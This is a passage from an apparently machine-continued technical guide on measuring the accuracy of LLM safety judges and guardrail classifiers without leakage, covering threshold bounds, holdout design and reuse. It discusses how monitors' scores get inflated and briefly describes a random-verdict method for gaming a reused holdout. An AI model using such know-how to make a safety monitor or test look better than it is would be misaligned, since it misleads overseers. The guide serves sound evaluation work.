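$$\theta_{.632} = 0.368\,\theta_{app} + 0.632\,\theta_{out}$$

In the same example this gives about 1%, which is nearly right. A later version, .632+, gives more weight to $\theta_{out}$ when the classifier overfits badly. Iba and colleagues found that all three methods worked well when there were at least about ten deaths per predictor. In smaller samples each could be biased, and not always in the same direction, so the bootstrap is least reliable when there are very few labels.

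Repeated items also cause a problem for judges with examples in their prompts, because a conversation that appears twice in a sample can end up in both the prompt and the test. Related items need care too. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide risk prediction, resampled whole patients instead of single visits and reset the thresholds in each sample. A safety team could resample users in the same way.

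### Choices that nobody can repeat

All three methods require the team to repeat, in every fold or resample, every choice that used the labels. A program can do this for thresholds and for a fixed list of prompts. It can also rerun an automatic prompt optimiser five times, which takes five times the compute. But a policy lead who has read the errors on all 400 conversations can't forget 80 of them and write the prompt again, let alone do so 200 times. Five people could each read a different four of the five folds and write a prompt, and the pooled score would then measure how well such a person's prompt typically performs, but few teams could spare five people.

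Cross-fitting the threshold of a hand-edited judge removes only the optimism that comes from tuning the threshold. The edits still inflate the score in every fold, because they were based on labels from all the folds. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, the bootstrap similarly did not repeat the tuning of the model's settings, so the paper describes its estimate of optimism as a lower bound. A safety team whose edits used all the labels can say that its corrected F1 is probably still too high.

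### A bound fixed in advance

In one case, a team can use the same labels, without folds, both to set the threshold and to make a valid claim about it. The team has to report a limit that the false positive rate is unlikely to exceed, rather than an estimate of the rate.

The earlier formula for a threshold above all *n* safe scores supplies such a limit. The chance that the true rate exceeds *r* is at most $(1-r)^n$, which depends only on the rule and the number of conversations, and the team knows both before it sees any scores. For 95% confidence, *n* has to be large enough that

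$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

So a limit of 5% requires at least 59 safe conversations, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Tong and colleagues also give minimum sizes for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and a 5% limit at 90% confidence, but they swap the two numbers. The correct minimums are 29 for the 10% limit and 45 for the 5% limit.

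With more safe conversations than the minimum, the team can allow some false positives and catch more unsafe conversations. This is Neyman-Pearson classification, in which the team limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The binomial formula from Tong and colleagues gives the number of false positives it can allow. For the 300 safe conversations in the running example and a limit of 5%, the options are as follows:

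| What the team requires | False positives allowed | Expected true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate of at most 5% | 15 | 5.3% | 57% |
| Expected true rate of at most 5% | 14 | 5.0% | 46% |
| 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% | 8 | 3.0% | 3% |

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared guarantees of the second and third kinds on several monitors, including one that used Llama Guard's scores. Both kinds kept false alarms within their limits. The guarantee that holds only on average led to a less cautious threshold and caught more failures on mathematics problems. They suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough labels. If a team relies on an average guarantee to promise a client fewer than 5% false alarms, it will break that promise nearly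 half the time.

The stricter guarantee lowers recall. With the two normal distributions that Tong and colleagues used, a threshold with a true false positive rate of exactly 5% catches 64% of unsafe items. Allowing only eight false positives in 300 reduces that to about 54%.

All 100 unsafe conversations still act as a holdout for recall, and all 300 safe ones support the limit on false alarms. None of the other methods makes fuller use of the 400 labels.

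The rule also works with the classes reversed. A team with only 20 unsafe conversations can set the threshold at the lowest of their scores and state with 95% confidence that recall is at least 86%. The holdout of 20, with 18 caught, could only support a lower bound of about 70%. If one unsafe conversation has a very low score, this threshold may cause many false alarms, but the team can measure the false alarm rate without bias on its safe conversations. One wrong label can have the same effect, so a second reviewer should check the conversation that sets the threshold.

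The claim rests on three assumptions:

- The conversations are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Fifty-nine conversations from six users don't count as 59.
- The team wrote the prompt and trained the model without using these conversations. If someone edited the prompt to stop false alarms on them, their scores are too low and the bound fails.
- The team fixed the limit, the confidence level and the rule beforehand.

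The limit still holds if the share of unsafe conversations changes, however. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) explains, for a related method, that error rates within a class depend only on that class, so a limit derived from a test set that is one-quarter unsafe still holds in traffic that is 1% unsafe. Precision does depend on the share of unsafe conversations, so it doesn't carry over in the same way. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also points out that a limit on false positives doesn't limit how many unsafe items the classifier misses.

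For its own detector, that paper proposes a different bound that holds for every threshold at once. A team could then choose any threshold after looking at the scores, but it would need at least 738 safe conversations for a 5% limit, instead of 59.

### Precision targets and lists of prompts

The Neyman-Pearson rule relies on the false positive rate moving in one direction as the threshold drops. Precision can rise or fall as it does, and prompts have no natural order. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that works in both cases.

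The team lists its candidate settings and picks a limit on the error rate. For each candidate it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were at the limit. A candidate passes if its p-value is below a threshold. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the simplest version of the method, the Bonferroni correction, sets the threshold at 5% divided by the number of candidates. With 95% confidence, every candidate that passes then meets the limit. The team can use the same data to choose among them by recall or any other score, "without concern about double-dipping", as Angelopoulos and colleagues put it. The guarantee covers only the error limit, though, and the chosen candidate's measured recall still tends to be too high.

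Suppose a team wants 90% precision and a threshold flags 120 conversations. The threshold passes with up to six wrong flags if it is the only one the team tests, but with at most three if it is one of 20. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this form with 20 thresholds and returns no threshold if none passes.

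Teams can avoid the correction by testing candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. For thresholds, the natural order is from strictest to most lenient. With 300 safe conversations, using this method for the false positive rate gives the same limit of eight false positives. The team must choose the order without looking at the labels it will test on. The other assumptions are the same as for Neyman-Pearson classification, but testing precision also requires the share of unsafe conversations to stay the same.

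Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied the method to prompts for judges that return only "block" or "allow". An optimiser wrote 20 prompts using training data. The team then used separate labels to test whether each prompt's missed-attack rate was below 10%, 20% or 30%, with 90% confidence, and kept the passing prompt that blocked the fewest harmless inputs. Whenever a prompt passed, its missed-attack rate on a third set of items was within the limit.

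In four of the 12 prompt-injection settings, no prompt passed. The test is hard to pass when labels are few. With 100 attacks, 20 prompts and a 10% limit, a prompt passes only if it misses at most two attacks. Jawad and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts after each test, using a procedure that restricts how much the rewriter learns from the test labels. The procedure found a passing prompt in all 12 settings, but some of these prompts blocked many harmless inputs. On one data set, with a 10% limit, the rewritten prompt let through 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for the best passing prompt from the fixed list.

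New kinds of attack or a change of judge model can invalidate the result, and it doesn't cover attackers who keep trying until something gets through.

### Choosing a method for 400 conversations

The right method for the team with 100 unsafe and 300 safe conversations depends mainly on what it has already done with them.

| How the team used the 400 labels | Method | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
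| To choose a threshold for the best F1 | Cross-fitting | Precision, recall and F1 from all 400 |
| To choose from a written list of prompts as well | Nested cross-validation | The same scores, for the selection procedure as a whole |
| Only to set a threshold that limits false alarms | Neyman-Pearson | A 5% limit with 95% confidence, and recall on all 100 unsafe conversations |
| To find a setting that meets a precision target | Learn then Test | That precision meets the target, or that no setting passed |
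| To rewrite the prompt after reading the errors | None of these | A score that is probably too high |

In the first case, cross-fitting takes a few lines of code and removes an error of perhaps one to three points. If recall came out at 0.80, the interval would be roughly 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.67 to 0.89 from a holdout of half the conversations. The bootstrap would do a similar job, but cross-fitting is simpler and doesn't test on repeated items. If other people will rely on the false alarm rate, the Neyman-Pearson limit is better than either, because it applies to the threshold the team will use.

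In the last case the team needs new labels, but it may not need many. If a finished judge flags none of 59 new safe conversations, its false positive rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, however the team tuned it. A judge with a true rate of 1% would pass this test 55% of the time, and the judge in the example, which flagged 13% of safe conversations, would almost certainly fail. The equivalent test for recall requires 59 new unsafe conversations. At the 0.2% rate Chu and colleagues found, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen prompts to find that many.

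## Keeping tuning items and gold items apart

New labels give an unbiased score only if the team doesn't use them for tuning. The safest way to ensure this is to assign each conversation to tuning or testing before anyone labels it.

| Step | Leakage it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Group related conversations | A test item has a near-copy in the judge's prompt or the tuning set |
| 2. Assign each group at random to the few-shot pool, tuning set or holdout, before anyone reviews it | Someone moves hard or easy items between sets after seeing them |
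| 3. Record every use of every label | Holdout labels reach the judge through a colleague or a tool |
| 4. Freeze the model, prompt, threshold and metric | The team chooses one of these by its score on the holdout |
| 5. Score the holdout once | The team picks the best of several versions or runs |

In all three sets, people should label the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Grouping related conversations

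If a team assigns conversations to the tuning and gold sets one at a time, related ones can end up in both. The same user may ask about a partner's phone on Monday and again on Thursday. A spammer may send one template hundreds of times with different names. The unsafe variants that Chu and colleagues generated from a single safe prompt also belong in the same set.

Items that share a user, a conversation or a template should go in the same group, along with any near-copies. If conversation A has the same user as B, and B is a near-copy of C, all three go in the same group. These chains can grow long, so a team may need to cap the number of conversations it takes from any one user.

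Related conversations also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each user contributes *m* conversations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge being right on one of a user's conversations and on another, then *n* conversations are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 conversations from 50 users and a correlation of 0.5, that is 80. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.80 would be 4.5 points instead of 2.8.

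Splitting by group makes the score an estimate of performance on new users and new templates. Suppose 30% of live conversations follow templates that are already in the tuning set, and the judge gets 95% of those right and 80% of the rest. Its live accuracy is 84.5%, but a grouped holdout would show about 80%. The lower figure is usually more useful for safety because people who want to get past a filter change their wording, but it understates the judge's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

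### Finding near-copies

User IDs and conversation IDs identify some groups, but finding near-copies requires searching the text. The simplest check looks for identical text after removing capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. A more flexible check counts the short word sequences that two texts share. A 20-word message contains 16 sequences of five words, and changing one word in the middle changes five of them. The two versions then share 11 of 21 distinct sequences, or 52%. This check can miss a full paraphrase, which may share no sequences with the original.

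To find paraphrases, teams use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Teams usually measure this similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check a classifier that judges an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. For each item in five public benchmarks, the researchers found the most similar item in their training data.

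On every benchmark, at most 0.3% of the users' instructions had a match in the training data with a similarity of 0.90 or more. Descriptions of the tools available to the agent overlapped much more, and on one benchmark about 29% had a match at that level. Zheng and colleagues point out that similarity alone can't show whether the overlap raised the scores, because two tools that do the same job will have similar descriptions anyway.

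They therefore removed the 186 of 3,000 training examples that contained a closely matching tool and trained the model again. Average F1 on four benchmarks was 80.9 before and 81.1 after. F1 rose by 4.2 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.6 on another. These changes could be ordinary variation between training runs, since they trained each version once. The test covered only the first stage of training. The final model also learned from 4,000 other examples with similar overlap, and they did not repeat the test for those.

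As another check, the team took 100 records of agent activity from a different source after training had finished. People labelled each record, and the team used none of them to tune the model or choose a version of it. StepGuard got 82 right (95% interval 73% to 88%). Its average accuracy on the three benchmarks of complete records was 83.0%, so there is no sign of a large drop, but 100 records are too few to rule out a drop of several points.

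No similarity cut-off is right for every data set. One way to choose one is to read a few dozen pairs at several levels of similarity and see where real copies stop appearing. Two texts can also have similar embeddings when their labels should differ. "How do I read my partner's messages?" and "How do I stop my partner reading my messages?" share a subject and most of their words. Putting them in the same group does no harm, but deleting one as a duplicate would remove a useful test of whether the judge applies the policy correctly.

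An embedding search also misses some related items, such as two long conversations that follow the same script with different details, or test prompts that two reviewers wrote from the same list of ideas. Finding these links requires a record of where each item came from.

### Holding out whole data sets

Texts can resemble each other in ways that reveal the label even when none is a copy of another. Fomin (2026) studied this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using classifiers that detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests. These were linear probes, which are simple models trained on an LLM's internal activations. The study used 105,000 items from 18 public data sets.

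Fomin first used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which items from every data set appear in both training and test folds. With the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then tested on each data set after training only on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four LLMs, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six data sets had official test sets, which allows a comparison for each source:

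| Data set | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when the whole data set was left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The likely reason is that a classifier can learn where a text came from instead of what makes it harmful. Fomin had 17 data sets after merging two similar ones. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the source of an item in those 11 gives away its label. A separate classifier identified an item's data set with up to 96.6% accuracy. Single-class data sets don't explain the whole accuracy gap, though, because it still averaged 12.5 points across five data sets that contained both classes.

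Part of the AUC gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores, its safe items can outrank another's unsafe items, which lowers the pooled AUC even if each classifier ranks its own items well. This probably happened, because the best threshold varied widely across the left-out data sets. The accuracy figures in the table don't have this problem, though the two columns use different samples of items.

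The ordinary score of 0.996 is valid for traffic that comes from the same 18 sources in the same proportions. It does not show that the classifier recognises attacks from new sources, which is what most buyers want to know. A team should therefore group its data according to the claim it wants to make. If a judge will handle new users of one product, grouping by user is enough. If the team plans to launch in another country or offer the judge to other companies, it should also hold out a whole language, product or data set. Fomin warns that the result depends on which data sets an evaluator includes, and can overstate or understate performance on live traffic.

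### Assigning items to the three sets

Once the groups exist, a program can assign each one to the tuning set or the gold set by applying a hash function to the group's ID. A hash function turns the ID into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that ID. The program uses the number to choose the set, so a user's later conversations go into the same set as the earlier ones.

If the team assigns conversations before review, it can't balance the sets by label. With 400 conversations, 100 of them unsafe, a random half will usually contain between 41 and 59 unsafe ones, which is tolerable. If only 20 are unsafe, a half may contain from 6 to 14, and the team may prefer to collect more before it opens the holdout.

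Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach courses on testing AI products, recommend in their guide *AI Evals* labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure an LLM judge should detect. They would use 10% to 20% as possible examples for the prompt, 40% to 45% for tuning, and the remaining 40% to 45% for one final test. With 400 conversations, that gives 40 to 80 possible prompt examples and 160 to 180 conversations each for tuning and testing. If 25% of the conversations were unsafe, the test set would contain about 40 to 45 unsafe ones.

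The guide also recommends 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples in both the development and test sets, where possible. Even 30 of each requires 120 items outside the few-shot pool, so a team needs at least 133 labels in total. With 100 labels, the test set would have about 22 failing examples. If the judge flagged 20 of them, the 95% interval for recall would run from 72% to 97%.

The small share for prompt examples makes sense because a judge's prompt rarely contains more than a few. The large share for testing suits a prompted judge better than a model that learns from thousands of labels, and the guide says that training a classifier may require a different split. A team that only needs to choose a threshold could apply one of the methods that use every label for both tuning and testing.

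Husain and Shankar released their advice as instructions for coding agents in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026). *Validate Evaluator*, the part on judges, recommends clear-cut cases as prompt examples, while OpenAI's guide recommends borderline ones. If the team has already assigned the items at random, it can pick either kind from the few-shot pool without making the holdout harder or easier.

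The sample code in *Validate Evaluator* splits individual items at random, keeping the proportions of the two labels equal. It doesn't group near-copies together, so a team that reuses the code could put them on both sides of the split.

### Recording uses and freezing the judge

A record of label use can be a spreadsheet with one row per use, listing the item, date, person and purpose. Reading an item should count as a use, because a policy lead who reads a holdout conversation may later write a rule for it.

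Holdout labels can end up being used for tuning without anyone deciding to do so. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, the company's LangSmith software can automatically insert people's corrections into a judge's prompt as examples. This may improve the judge, but if the feature is on when a reviewer corrects verdicts on holdout items, the answers go into the prompt. It is safer to store holdout labels in a separate file that the judge's developers and their tools can't open.

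Before scoring the holdout, the team should write down everything that could change the result:

- the exact model version and settings, since providers can update a model without changing its general name
- the full prompt, including its examples
- the threshold and the main metric
- how many times the judge will run on each item, and how the team will combine the verdicts
- what happens when the judge gives no usable answer

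The last item, how to count unreadable answers, is easy to forget. If a judge returns unreadable answers for six of 200 conversations, counting them as correct instead of wrong adds three percentage points to accuracy. Someone who decides how to count them after seeing the score may unintentionally choose the option that makes the result look better.

The team then runs the judge on the holdout and reports the score, even if it is disappointing. If a technical fault, such as a file with missing text, spoils the run, the team can fix it and run the judge again, as long as it would have done the same after a good score. The team should report the fix and the rerun.

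### Testing successive versions on one holdout

Most teams test more than one version, and each test on the same holdout is another chance for a weak version to pass by luck. Suppose a team releases a version only if it catches at least 40 of the 50 unsafe conversations in the holdout. Nobody reads the errors, and the developers learn only whether the version passed. A version with a true recall of 75% has a 26% chance of passing. If the team tests five such versions and their errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes. Real versions share many errors, so the chance would be lower, but still above 26%.

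Scores reveal more than a pass or fail does. Imagine someone who writes down random verdicts for 200 holdout conversations, 101 times over, and receives only the accuracy of each set. They reverse every set that scored below half, then take a majority vote for each conversation. On average, each set now agrees with about 52.8% of the labels. For *k* sets and *n* conversations, the expected accuracy of the majority vote on the holdout is roughly

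$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal probability. Here that is 71%. On new conversations the method would be right half the time, because it never uses the text. Blum and Hardt (2015) described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. No honest team does this, but a team that keeps every change that raises the holdout score is doing something similar more slowly.

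Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain how to limit the damage by limiting what developers learn. One of their arguments counts the possible histories. If the holdout has given ten yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of answers, so the developers' next version can take at most 1,024 forms. A guarantee that covers all of them covers the version they actually build. For *H* possible histories and *n* items, measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by no more than the following margin, with 95% confidence:

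$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(H/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With a holdout of 200, the margins for the eleventh version are:

| What developers learned about the first ten versions | Possible histories | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 8.7 |
| Pass or fail, with no more than two passes | 56 | 13.2 |
| Pass or fail | 1,024 | 15.8 |
| The exact number of correct verdicts | 201¹⁰ | 37.4 |

These are worst cases, and the usual error would be much smaller. But they show why a team should release as little as possible, and why a long run of "no improvement" answers does less harm than a list of exact scores.

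### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the holdout. For a judge, it would work like this:

1. The developers measure a new version on the tuning set and submit it.
2. The program scores the version on the holdout and checks whether the two scores differ by more than a set tolerance. It adds a little random noise to the comparison.
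3. If the difference is within the tolerance, the program only confirms this, and the developers keep using the tuning score.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new holdout.

The paper's introduction describes the score in step 4 as the training score plus noise. That appears to be a slip, because the developers already know the training score.

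The noise makes it hard to learn anything about a single item, so developers can't fit the judge to individual labels. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. The number of versions the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout if the developers don't overfit too often.

However, sampling error makes Thresholdout hard to use with only 200 items in each set. If a judge's true accuracy is 0.80, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of four points, so a judge with no overfitting would exceed a four-point tolerance about 32% of the time. If the holdout contains harder conversations, nearly every version will exceed the tolerance and soon use up the budget. Thresholdout is better suited to holdouts with many thousands of items.

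The Ladder is simpler. The program keeps the best holdout score so far and publishes a new score, rounded, only if a new version beats the old best by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the old best again. Small lucky gains therefore stay hidden, and the random-verdict method stops working because nearly every submission gets the same reply. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the proof relies on the program's replies having a short description, which is the same idea as counting histories. The guarantee applies only to the best score.

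A small team can imitate the Ladder by hand. One person holds the labels and tells the developers only whether a new version beat the old one by at least a set margin, such as five points.

### How much harm reuse has done in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had spoiled two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy was lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

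The pattern of results doesn't match severe overfitting. If developers had fitted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, they gained more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could check their entries repeatedly against one set of labels, and the organisers used another set only for the final ranking. A comparison of the two sets of scores showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

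This evidence supports reusing a large holdout for its scores, but it provides little evidence about a team that reads its judge's errors on 200 conversations. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. With that many items, the best of the ten equally good prompts in the earlier example would score only about 0.6 points too high, instead of 4.4. Public competitors also see only scores, whereas a safety team can read the conversations its judge got wrong.

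### Replacing a used holdout

The simplest remedy is to move a used holdout into the tuning set and label a new one. The old labels remain useful because a larger tuning set makes it easier to tell good prompts from ones that scored well by chance. *AI Evals* similarly recommends returning to development and reserving a new, untouched test set when a judge has overfitted.

A new holdout also lets the team compare the old judge with the new one by running both on the same conversations, since its labels haven't influenced either judge. If the team instead compared the new judge's score on the new holdout with the old judge's score on last year's holdout, any difference could come from changes in the judge, changes in the conversations, or both.

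Replacing the holdout after every version may still be a poor use of labels. Suppose a team has 600 spare conversations and expects to test three versions. At an accuracy of 0.80, testing each version on a fresh 200 gives a standard error of 2.8 points, while testing each on all 600 gives 1.6 points. Reuse gives the more accurate estimate here, because the best of the three versions would score only about 1.4 points too high on average even if they were equally good and their errors independent, and less if they shared most of their errors.

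That calculation assumes that developers see only the scores. A reasonable rule is to allow a few score-only tests on a large holdout, record how many are run, and retire the holdout as soon as someone working on the judge reads the judge's errors on it. If the team needs to understand one bad error, it can move that conversation's group into the tuning set, but it should still report the score with the group included, because removing a failure would itself raise the score.

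### Disclosing reuse

Under STARD 2015, a standard checklist for reporting studies of medical diagnostic tests, researchers should define each cut-off, give the reason for it, and distinguish cut-offs fixed in advance from exploratory ones. They should also report whether the people reading the test knew the correct diagnosis, and whether those making the diagnosis knew the test result. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items for tests that use AI, covering data sets, the AI test and its evaluation, and bias between groups of patients.

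Neither checklist forbids a cut-off chosen from the data. Both would let a reader tell a sensitivity of 90% at a threshold fixed last year from the same figure at the best of 101 thresholds. Safety evaluations can meet the same standard in a paragraph. For the judge tuned on all 400 conversations, a statement might read:

The developers measured the judge's precision (0.70), recall (0.84) and F1 (0.76) on 400 conversations that reviewers had labelled before it ran. They had already used all 400 to compare ten prompts and to choose the threshold of 0.45, which gave the highest F1. Five of the 400 appear with their labels in the judge's prompt, and one developer revised the policy after reading the judge's errors on the full set. These scores are therefore resubstitution estimates and are probably too high for new conversations from the same source. The developers had no holdout set and have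 not measured how much too high the scores are. Precision will be much lower in use because unsafe conversations make up 25% of this set but about 1% of live traffic.

A reader can use the number of prompts, the rule for choosing the threshold and the number of unsafe items to estimate roughly how much choosing the prompt and threshold inflated the scores. The effect of the policy revision is harder to judge, so the developers should also publish the policy from before anyone read the errors, with its scores at the original threshold of 0.50. If they later score the finished judge on new conversations, they should report that result beside the old one and give the date they froze the judge.
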